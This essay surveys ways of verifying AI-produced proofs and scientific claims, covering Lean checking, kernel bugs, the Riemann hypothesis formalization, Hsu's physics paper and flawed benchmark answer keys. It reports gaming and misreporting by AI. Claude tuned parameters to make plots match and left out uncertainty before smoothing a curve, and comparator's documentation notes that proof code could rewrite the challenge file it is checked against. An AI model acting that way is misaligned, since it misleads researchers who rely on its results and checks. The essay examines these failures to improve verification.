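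Tanswell and Berg think this is largely an illusion for any proof of considerable complexity. They use Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which the machine does the creative work and a person watches for its errors. People are bad at staying alert for rare mistakes, and staying alert gets harder as the model improves. Referees have also learned where human authors tend to make mistakes, but a model may make one in a passage that any competent mathematician would get right.

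They may be right about vigilance, but accepted proofs can become more reliable even as the referee becomes less alert, if the model improves enough. Suppose that half of a model's proofs are correct, and that a referee accepts 40% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the correct ones. About 70% of the accepted proofs are then correct. If the model improves until 95% of its proofs are correct, and the less attentive referee now accepts 80% of the wrong ones, about 96% of the accepted proofs are correct.

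Someone deciding whether to rely on a result often needs only a high probability that it is correct. Tanswell and Berg's argument still matters to that reader because it is a reason not to assume that a judge's error rates will stay the same on a new kind of problem. Gonzalez and colleagues' results show that this is a practical concern, since DeepSeek-V3 was too harsh in complex analysis while other judges were far too lenient in combinatorics. A judge's score on coursework is therefore weak evidence of how well it will check a research proof, particularly in a field where nobody has compared the judge with experts.

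## Checking a proof by computer

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof against fixed rules, so its result doesn't vary between runs or depend on how convincing the text is. But it can check only proofs written in its own formal language, and its result applies only to the formal statement. Lean, the proof assistant most mathematicians use, has a large shared library called Mathlib, which contains reviewed definitions of standard objects such as the complex numbers.

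### A one-line theorem

The starter problem on a public leaderboard for AI provers, Lean's *2 + 2 = 4*, has a solution that fits on one line:

```lean
theorem two_plus_two_eq_four : (2 : Nat) + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement is between the first colon after the name and `:=`. `Nat` means the natural numbers. The proof comes after `:=`. Here it is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which Lean accepts if both sides evaluate to the same result.

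The kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs, tests the claim that 2 + 2 = 4 against the definition of addition. S(*n*) means the number after *n*. Addition has two rules, *n* + 0 = *n* and *n* + S(*m*) = S(*n* + *m*). So 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)), which is 4. If the claim were 2 + 2 = 5, the two sides would differ and the kernel would reject the proof.

People rarely write out every step of a longer proof. They use small programs called tactics to search for the steps, or have a language model write the code. Errors in a tactic or in the model's code can't get an invalid proof accepted, because the kernel checks the finished proof whatever produced it.

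There are two ways to get a false statement past Lean without breaking any rule:

```lean
theorem unfinished : (2 : Nat) + 2 = 5 := sorry

axiom shortcut : (2 : Nat) + 2 = 5
theorem finished : (2 : Nat) + 2 = 5 := shortcut
#print axioms finished
```

`sorry` marks a missing proof. Lean accepts the theorem for now, with a warning, so that people can work on other parts first. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and `finished` produces no warning even though it relies on the axiom `shortcut`. The last line makes Lean list the axioms behind `finished`, including `shortcut`. If a theorem relies on a `sorry`, even indirectly through other lemmas, the same command lists `sorryAx`.

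Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second picks an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal. Any further axiom needs a good reason. Rute (2025) would tolerate an axiom that assumes an important earlier result too hard to formalize, but thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

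### Kevin Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained what a reader should make of the phrase "checked in Lean". His post, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), has four questions:

1. Does the Lean statement match the statement in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, with no altered definitions and no added axioms?
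4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Only the first question needs mathematical judgement. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the obvious way to write the theorem gives a false statement.

That slip is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the computer will then accept the proof. Someone who wrote "*n* is at least 3 and less than 3" by mistake could prove the result at once, because no such *n* exists.

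A paper sometimes comes with Lean code that doesn't contain its main theorem. Buzzard estimates that this is true of about 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI papers from October that came with Lean code. One of them claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the Lean code proved every paper's main theorem.

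Compiling a proof mostly takes computing power. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean code. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on the code, and he made no claims about it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also runs such code in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, because Lean code can in theory delete files.

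The third question is whether code that compiles proves the intended theorem. A file can, for example, redefine a familiar symbol or introduce contradictory assumptions some way above the theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof is then worthless, however natural the theorem looks. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones and recommends checking both with a tool called comparator.

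To use comparator, the user writes a short challenge file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The model supplies a separate solution file. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user also lists the theorems to compare and the axioms to allow. The tool then checks whether the solution proves exactly the challenge statement using only the allowed axioms. Its documentation, copied on ecosyste.ms, warns users not to compile the solution before running the tool, because the solution's code could rewrite the challenge file to match what the solution proves.

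### Bugs in the kernel

Buzzard's last question became urgent in the summer of 2026. The Collatz conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. It was accepted by the official kernel and by nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

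The proof exploited a missing check in the official kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example. Nanoda had that check, but the copy in question was a week old and had a different bug, which Bailey's project had since fixed.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared keeping such a checker to towing a spare car that breaks down too. De Moura, who created Lean, replied that a false proof had been accepted only because of two unrelated bugs in two programs, and that users should keep both programs up to date. De Moura's argument is stronger for anyone checking a proof today, because a current copy of nanoda should have rejected that proof.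 Paulson may also know of no such case because false proofs have rarely passed a kernel.

A third checker, lean4lean, would have been no help, because its author had copied that part of the official kernel's design, including the bug.

Lean now comes with four extra checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory contains none. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so Breitner also had con-leche translated into Rust, under the name con-ron.

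This is somewhat circular because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. But a false theorem would then have to exploit a flaw in con-leche and also get past the other programs. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to.

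### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that he published a four-page note with the code but no paper. No referee could have read the code in a reasonable time, because reading one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

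The statement was already in Mathlib, where specialists in Lean and number theory had examined it. It has five parts:

| Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number *s*, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at *s*, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and *s* is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is 1/2. |

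The third line excludes the "trivial" zeros, which are already known. The fourth excludes the point 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value at that point, and the fourth line keeps it from affecting the hypothesis.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the results of the first day's checks, which Sutherland ran with Claude Code. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had altered the definition of the zeta function. The five main theorems used only the three standard axioms. These theorems include the Riemann hypothesis and the same claim for Dirichlet *L*-functions, a family of related functions.

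Sutherland exported the proof as a plain file of 61.6 gigabytes (7.7 compressed), so others can recheck it without compiling anything. The file contains every logical step but no program that could interfere with the checking.

| Checker | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| nanoda | Accepted the full export | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
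| lean4lean | Accepted every module, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit | Not given |
| Official kernel | Accepted every module; still working through the export that evening | Much longer, because it uses one thread |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one construction in it. A newer version of con-leche supported it.

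On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which went through Buzzard's four questions. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. Two separate tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other people had accepted the export.

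Claude helped to find this proof and also wrote con-leche, so con-leche might miss an error that Claude also missed in the proof. The official kernel and nanoda largely remove this concern, since both existed before con-leche and have different authors.

### Why a few lines are enough

A reader who wants to rely on the Riemann hypothesis needs to understand the five lines of the statement and the definitions they use. The other 17 million lines don't have to mean what they appear to mean. For example, a lemma about "primes" might rest on a faulty definition of a prime. The kernel checks whether the lemma, as stated, supports the next step, and the proof fails if it doesn't. If the lemma does support the next step, its name is misleading but the conclusion still follows, because the final statement doesn't use the faulty definition.

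This works so well here because the zeta function was already in Mathlib. Other people had used the definition for years, and it gives known values, such as π²/6 at 2. A new definition that an AI wrote for one theorem hasn't been through years of use by other people.

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, is a harder case. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof, but according to the Xena Project post, a reader has to trust around 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions to know what it proves. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

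The proof is good evidence that no wrong definition has left a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof would exist. But a definition that let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof can't rule out that mistake. Somebody has to check for it by reading the 5,600 lines, which is far less work than reading the 250,000 lines of library code that the statement's file imports.

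### A correct Lean proof beside a wrong written one

Alpöge published Lean code but no paper. For some of its results, OpenAI has published both. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why it is a mistake to treat the code as proof that the paper is correct.

GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof relied on the claims that the expression equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative. At *x* = 0, the expression is 1 but this product is −1. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which is 1 at *x* = 0. It can't be negative when *x* is at least −1, because the first factor is a square and the second is at least 0.

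When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem now had a valid proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

This is expected when a model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, because the model has to replace any false step. If someone asked a model to formalize Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem, the model could succeed only by using a different argument, and the finished code would not show Kempe's mistake.

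Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The claimed result is that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on it. One lemma in the paper concerns an auxiliary equation with a given function *F* on its right-hand side. According to the paper, the first *m* derivatives of the solution are controlled if the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are. The closest Lean theorem requires control of the first *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*.

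The extra derivative comes from a different calculation. Both versions break *F* into waves of frequency *k* and add up their contributions. Controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* makes the contribution at frequency *k* shrink like 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4). Solving the equation multiplies this by |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by |*k*|^*m*, which leaves 1/|*k*|³. The sum of these terms is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a sum with 1/|*k*|⁴ instead, so it requires one more derivative.

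The paper's estimate therefore looks right, and nothing here casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the paper is correct. But the Lean code does not support reusing the lemma for a function with only *m* + 4 derivatives.

Elsewhere, the paper bounds a term involving the pressure by a single measure of how far apart two solutions are. The Lean version uses a different argument to prove a bound that also depends on the size of the gradient of their difference. The paper's own bound has no Lean proof, so a referee still needs to check it.

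Someone who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean proof and ignore the paper, but anyone who wants to learn the method or use a lemma elsewhere has to treat the paper like any other unrefereed manuscript.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also make a much stronger claim, that faithful translation by AI is harder than any computational problem. The usual benchmark for such claims is the halting problem, the task of writing a program that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists.

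Bastounis and colleagues use a textbook in their argument that defines *n* as the smallest number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook's author then uses *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) in a trivial identity, (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. If the equation has a solution for every number, *n* doesn't exist, and neither does *r*. Bastounis and colleagues require a faithful translator to reject the text in that case.

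For a single *n*, finding out whether the equation has a solution is as hard as the halting problem, because a search for a solution may never end. The translator has to know whether there is any *n* for which the equation has no solution. Even a machine that could instantly answer the question for each *n* might check one *n* after another forever, without establishing that the equation has a solution for all of them. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there is" lead to even harder problems, with no limit to the difficulty.

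The mathematics is sound, but it rules out only a translator that gets *every possible text* right, which is a weaker claim than the slogan. Similarly, no general method can solve the halting problem, yet programmers prove every day that particular programs stop. Human translators can't handle every case either.

The result also depends on making the translator decide whether *r* exists. The translator could instead write "there is such an *n*" as a separate claim, with `sorry` in place of a proof. That would show the reader exactly what the author had assumed. Translating a statement doesn't require knowing whether it is true. Mathlib, for example, contains a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

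The practical danger in the example is more serious than the theoretical limit. Lean's operation for "the smallest number in this set" returns 0 when the set is empty. For the equation *x* + *y* = *n*, which always has the solution *x* = *n* and *y* = 0, a careless translation gives *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the identity. A reader who doesn't know this convention would see nothing wrong with the code.

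### Matching a paper to its Lean code

Translating a whole book leaves far more room for such mistakes than translating a single theorem. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other models had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one of the books. Meta had counted 56% of that book's target statements as formalized, but McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error.

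*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that audits a paper one result at a time. For each definition, lemma or theorem, ordinary software picks out the 20 most similar statements in the Lean code. A language model then judges whether any of them matches it fully, partly or not at all. Separate software checks every lemma the match depends on for a `sorry`. The model isn't given the outcome of that check and can't make an unproved result count as proved.

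In one mismatch from their test, a paper on number patterns claims that one constant works for every set of numbers, while the Lean version states only that each set has a constant that works. The Lean version is much weaker, since each set could need a different constant, but the two statements differ only in the order of a few symbols. Another lemma in the same project had a faithful statement, but its proof relied on a `sorry` several steps away.

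Venturim and colleagues tested the tool on 98 results from three projects. Two people had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Results put in the right category | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Reports of "formalized" that were wrong | 17.9% | 0% |
| Fully formalized results that the tool recognized | 85.7% | 52.4% |

The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 50 of the 98 results had no counterpart, so a tool that always answered "missing" would have scored 51%. The second row matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a theorem. GPT-6 Sol is the better choice for that purpose because it never approved a partial match, though it rejected about half of the faithful ones, often over something as minor as a rounded number. With only 23 partial matches, this result is still compatible with an underlying false acceptance rate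 of up to about 12%. Only seven results were fully formalized, so the last row is very rough.

LeanTrail checks for `sorry` but not for added axioms, so a user still has to print the axioms separately. Venturim and colleagues also want a person to confirm every "formalized" verdict. Doing so requires comparing two statements, which is much less work than finding the right one among hundreds.

Authors can avoid part of the problem by formalizing their own papers, because they know what each theorem is supposed to mean and can correct the paper if the Lean version needs another condition. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow.

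### Proof without understanding

Five days after Alpöge's release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers. Hardly anyone could explain why the hypothesis was true, even though people knew that it was.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had raised a general form of this objection in 1979, about formal proofs concerning computer programs. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use its ideas elsewhere, and in doing so they are likely to find any mistake. Nobody would do this with thousands of lines of formal logic, they said, so people would never trust a formal proof as much.

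Later events have weakened this as an argument about correctness. The Riemann proof did go through a social process, but that process dealt with the statement, the export and the checkers. Dozens of people repeated the same test and compared their results. The traditional process had missed the error in Voevodsky's lemma for years and had exhausted Hales's referees.

The objection is much stronger as an argument about understanding. Bastounis and colleagues point out that mathematicians care about the Riemann hypothesis largely because they expect the ideas in its proof to help with other problems, and hardly anyone will look for those ideas in millions of lines of code. The 25 Fields medallists who criticized AI companies in September 2026 likewise regard solving problems as a stand-in for the real aim, insight. Buzzard similarly said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat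 formalization. In that case, people already understood the theorem from Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s.

A theorem that nobody understands can still be useful. The Miller–Rabin test normally shows only that a number is very probably prime. But mathematicians proved decades ago that if the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet *L*-functions, every composite number *n* fails the test for some starting value below 2(ln *n*)². Alpöge's release includes that version of the hypothesis, so passing the test for all of the roughly 106,000 starting values now proves that a 100-digit number is prime, even if the person running the test doesn't understand Alpöge's argument.

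Mathematicians can also start from a formal proof when they want to understand an argument. They already know that the argument works, so they won't spend years on it only to find a gap, and they can trace which lemmas each step depends on. A model could write the explanation for them, but it might describe a different argument from the one in the code. This would be the reverse of the problem with OpenAI's papers, and a specialist would have to compare the explanation with the code.

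Some of Lean's leading developers and users worry more about the pace. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the idea of formalizing the whole subject, but think that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A hasty definition may be good enough for its original theorem. But once thousands of other theorems depend on it, somebody has to work out exactly what it means, and by then it will be much harder to change.

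## Checking technical claims that no proof can settle

A proof assistant can confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of equations, but not that the equations describe a real bridge, cell or patient. In physics, biology, medicine and engineering, readers have to combine several weaker checks:

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the result separately | Slips in arithmetic or algebra, wrong signs | A wrong assumption that both calculations share |
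| Check units and limiting cases | Missing quantities, impossible behaviour at the extremes | Wrong pure numbers, errors that vanish at the extremes |
| Run the code | Missing or broken code, reported numbers that the code doesn't produce | Code that runs but calculates the wrong thing |
| Compare with data | Predictions that don't match what happens | A wrong model that somebody adjusted until it matched |
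| Repeat the experiment | Chance results, one laboratory's mistakes, invented data | A flaw in the design that the repeat copies |

Readers can easily overlook that a replication may repeat the original study's error. If a study links coffee to lung cancer only because coffee drinkers smoke more, a second study with the same design will find the same link.

### A formula for a bending shelf

Checking units and limiting cases takes only pen and paper. A limiting case is an extreme situation in which the reader already knows the answer. Suppose someone asks a model how far the free end of a shelf sinks when the other end is fixed to a wall. The shelf has length *L*, and a load of weight *F* rests at distance *a* from the wall. *E* is the stiffness of the material, measured in newtons per square metre. *I* depends on the shape of the shelf's cross-section and is measured in metres to the fourth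 power.

The answer must be a length. A load against the wall (*a* = 0) should not bend the shelf, and engineering handbooks give *FL*³/(3*EI*) for a load at the free end (*a* = *L*). The table compares three wrong formulas with the correct one, which is in the last row.

| Formula | Units | Load at the wall | Load at the free end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fa*(3*L* − *a*)/(6*EI*) | None | 0 | *FL*²/(3*EI*) |
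| *FL*²(3*L* − *a*)/(6*EI*) | Metres | *FL*³/(2*EI*) | *FL*³/(3*EI*) |
| *Fa*(3*L*² − *a*²)/(6*EI*) | Metres | 0 | *FL*³/(3*EI*) |
| *Fa*²(3*L* − *a*)/(6*EI*) | Metres | 0 | *FL*³/(3*EI*) |

The first formula gives a pure number instead of a length. The second has the right units, but according to it a load against the wall bends the shelf more than a load at the free end.

The third formula passes every test in the table but is still wrong. For a softwood board one metre long, 20 centimetres wide and 3 centimetres thick, with 50 kilograms halfway along it, the correct formula gives a sag of about 1.1 centimetres, and the third gives 2.5. A separate derivation would reveal the error, and so would measuring the sag of a real board under that load.

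### What these checks found in a real calculation

In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes how he used only written instructions to guide Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the debris from particle collisions. After three days he had a 20-page draft with plots that matched his expectations, but the formula that everything else depended on was wrong. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it, and Schwartz needed hours to confirm that this was the problem.

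He then told Claude to do the field's standard cross-checks, including limiting cases, and each one revealed mistakes in the equations or the code. But one formula passed a limiting-case check trivially. It multiplied a known result by a correction factor, so it would return the known result when the factor was 1 even if the rest of the physics was wrong.

The other checks had gaps too. Claude had adjusted parameters to make its plots match, so the agreement was no evidence that the theory was right. In another plot, it left out one source of uncertainty because the effect seemed too large, then smoothed the curve. Rerunning that code would have produced the same misleading plot. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. They caught many errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

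Schwartz considers the final paper a valuable contribution, and it took two weeks instead of the usual year. He could correct the model's mistakes because he already knew how to do the calculation. Newer models make fewer such mistakes.

### The paper built on an idea from GPT-5

Some claims in physics are harder to check because the dispute is about what a calculation means. In 2025 Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University published *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* in Physics Letters B. He explains in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that the main idea came from GPT-5. He used some model instances to propose steps and others to check them.

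Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear because the rule for how a system changes does not depend on the system's current state. In 1989, Steven Weinberg proposed a nonlinear version in which it does. Hsu wanted to know whether such theories are compatible with relativity.

Relativity allows many ways of dividing spacetime into successive moments, and predictions should not depend on which one a physicist chooses. Hsu derived a condition for this independence. When two places are too far apart for light to connect them, moving the first forward slightly in time and then the second must give the same result as moving them in the opposite order.

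Hsu tested three nonlinear models. In Weinberg's kind, the rule at each point depends only on the state at that point. This kind met the condition if one assumes microcausality, which means that the order of operations at two such distant places makes no difference. The other two models failed because the rule at one point also depends on other points. One of them was a recent model that Kaplan and Rajendran had designed to prevent faster-than-light influences. Hsu then argued that nonlinear evolution destroys microcausality, so Weinberg's kind would fail as well.

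Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London criticized the paper in a blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). He first called it unnecessary, because Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown 35 years earlier that nonlinear theories allow signals faster than light. Two days later he added a more serious objection, which he set out formally in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Oppenheim, Hsu's condition tests whether a theory is local and says nothing about whether it is linear:

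| | Rule depends on one point | Rule depends on other points too |
|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | Passes | Fails |
| Nonlinear theory | Passes, given microcausality | Fails |

A test for nonlinearity should give different results in the two rows, but the results differ only between the columns. Hsu's paper covers every case in the table except the linear theory in the right-hand column. Testing one such theory would have revealed the problem.

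In Oppenheim's main example, Alice and Bob share a pair of particles whose spins are always opposite. The rule for Bob's particle depends on its average spin, which starts at zero. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin pointing up, Bob's points down. Its average spin is no longer zero, so the rule for his particle changes at once, however far away he is. Hsu's condition doesn't cover measurements like Alice's.

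Hsu replied in the comments on the blog post. He understood Kaplan and Rajendran to believe that their model escaped the older argument, and he asked whether Oppenheim agreed. Their model fails the new condition, which Hsu suggested might be "more powerful than you think". He also thought the question deserved another look because physicists still propose such theories. His reply does not address the objection about locality, though he may have written it before Oppenheim raised that point.

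In *AI's First Physics Paper*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri agrees with Oppenheim about locality but thinks the condition could still be useful for ruling out models like Kaplan and Rajendran's. He also pointed out that Torre and Varadarajan showed in 1994 that the formalism Hsu used breaks down in more than two dimensions, even for the simplest quantum field. Hsu answered that their result concerns large changes in how one divides spacetime, while his condition concerns tiny ones, but Varadarajan disagreed.

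In February 2026 Lajos Diósi challenged Hsu's claim about microcausality in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*. He gave a fuller argument that September in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*. Once the starting state is fixed, the average that the rule depends on is a definite number at each moment. The fields then change as they would under an ordinary rule that varies with time. Such a rule preserves microcausality, so Weinberg's kind of theory meets Hsu's condition.

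Hsu's central claim is therefore probably wrong, but his critics disagree about whether Weinberg's theory violates relativity. Oppenheim thinks it does, while Diósi thinks its equations are compatible with relativity even though measurements could be used to send signals faster than light. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (November 2026) presents a nonlinear theory of gravity that meets the condition, and argues that a suitable treatment of measurement prevents such signals.

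Peer review seems to have had some effect on Hsu's paper. The page for his podcast episode, Manifold's *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, calls the Kaplan–Rajendran model a "referee-driven test case", so a referee probably asked for it. Kajuri thinks that part is potentially the paper's most important result. The journal still published a central claim that Diósi disputed in two pages. Unlike much of the Bogdanovs' work, the paper was clear enough for other physicists to identify the step they thought was wrong.

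The referees may not have known where the idea came from. Hsu's acknowledgements say that AI was used "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", and a commenter on Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* objected that this leaves out GPT-5's main contribution. Asking another model to review the paper would not have helped much at the time, since Oppenheim reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the flaw until he pointed them towards it.

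### A fake paper across two fields

A paper that combines two fields can be hard to check even if its mistakes are simple. In April 2026 a researcher at the University of Virginia had Claude Opus 4.6 fabricate such a paper and then listed its faults in *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026). The fabricated paper, which nobody submitted, looked like a submission to the NeurIPS conference, with professional figures, a theorem and 35 references to real papers.

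The fake paper's main claim was that a neural network could predict how proteins fold from gene activity in single cells. Gene activity data measure the amount of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions for making a protein. That amount gives some idea of how much protein a cell is making, but not of how that protein folds.

A biologist could reject the paper for that reason alone, but a machine learning specialist reviewing it for NeurIPS might accept the claim as established biology. The specialist would be better placed to notice that the theorem's proof skips every important step, and that the network combines three kinds of data without any common basis for comparing them. A biologist might assume that the proof and the network were sound. Only someone who knew both fields could judge how the biology and the machine learning fit together.

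The same problem affected the references, which were real but had nothing to do with the claims they were cited for. For example, the output reported 847 possible drug targets and claimed that concurrent studies had confirmed 23 of them. The three papers cited for this dated from 2017, 2019 and 2022, and none had looked for drug targets.

Other faults took less specialist knowledge to find. The link to the code led to an error page. The new method beat all eight rival methods on every measure, but the results had no error bars to show how much each score varies between training runs. A five-point lead means little if a method's own score varies by five points from run to run.

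The researcher then gave the paper to Claude Opus 4.6 in a new conversation and asked for a review. Claude found the false biological premise, the invalid proof, the missing error bars and the dead link, and recommended a "strong reject". This is encouraging, but the paper was deliberately absurd, and the researcher did not report how Claude judged sound papers. Hsu's paper was a harder test because most of its calculations were correct.

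### When the answer key is wrong

Experts make mistakes, but tests of models usually treat an expert's answer as the truth. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. To make the answers easy to check, the team usually supplied values for the quantities in a problem and asked for a number instead of a formula.

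GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 a problem. The team at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected their solutions, all of those answers turned out to be right.

Comparing two separate solutions worked well here because an exact number is hard to reach by luck. But if Astra made the same error as the answer key, its wrong answer would have been marked correct. Such shared errors are probably rare, though they are a little more likely because some of the experts used AI tools to solve their problems.

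The weaker models made mistakes like the one in Schwartz's project. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied formulas from a paper about five dimensions to a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime.

The answer keys in chemistry and biology can be much less reliable. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. Leading models had failed every question, and experts then reviewed the questions in two stages. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. With help from one of these systems and outside experts, it found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points).

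Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the literature supported about half of the answers and that another fifth depended on interpretation. A contradiction with the literature does not prove that an answer is wrong, since published research has errors too.

The way the organizers chose questions may explain much of this. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have wrong answers in the key. A model that answers those 50 correctly will appear to fail them all. If it also fails 20% of the other 950, the organizers keep 240 questions, and 21% of those have wrong answers, compared with 5% at the start. Reviewers had little chance to remove the flawed questions, because their instructions limited them to five minutes per question.

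In response, the makers of the exam checked a health-focused subset themselves and revised their paper in September 2025. Experts disputed 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. Part of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore comes from how each team counted disagreements. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

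If 29% of the answers in the answer key are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly will score only 71%. A model that scores much higher must be giving some of the key's wrong answers.

### How quickly each field finds mistakes

Calculations and software give the fastest feedback. A program can compare two numbers instantly, and a second model can solve a typical *TheoPhysEval* problem for a few dollars. Checking an engineering claim is nearly as quick when someone can test the part itself, as with the shelf, but much slower when the claim is that a bridge will last 50 years. Engineers can speed up the wear with heavier or more frequent loads, but then they have to assume that the bridge would fail in the same way in normal use.

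Theoretical physicists can check calculations quickly, but they take longer to judge the ideas behind them. Oppenheim found a serious objection to Hsu's paper within days, but a year later physicists still disagreed about what nonlinear theories imply. Chandra and colleagues point out that researchers reach a calculation with a checkable answer only late in their work, after building a theory and choosing a question to study with it.

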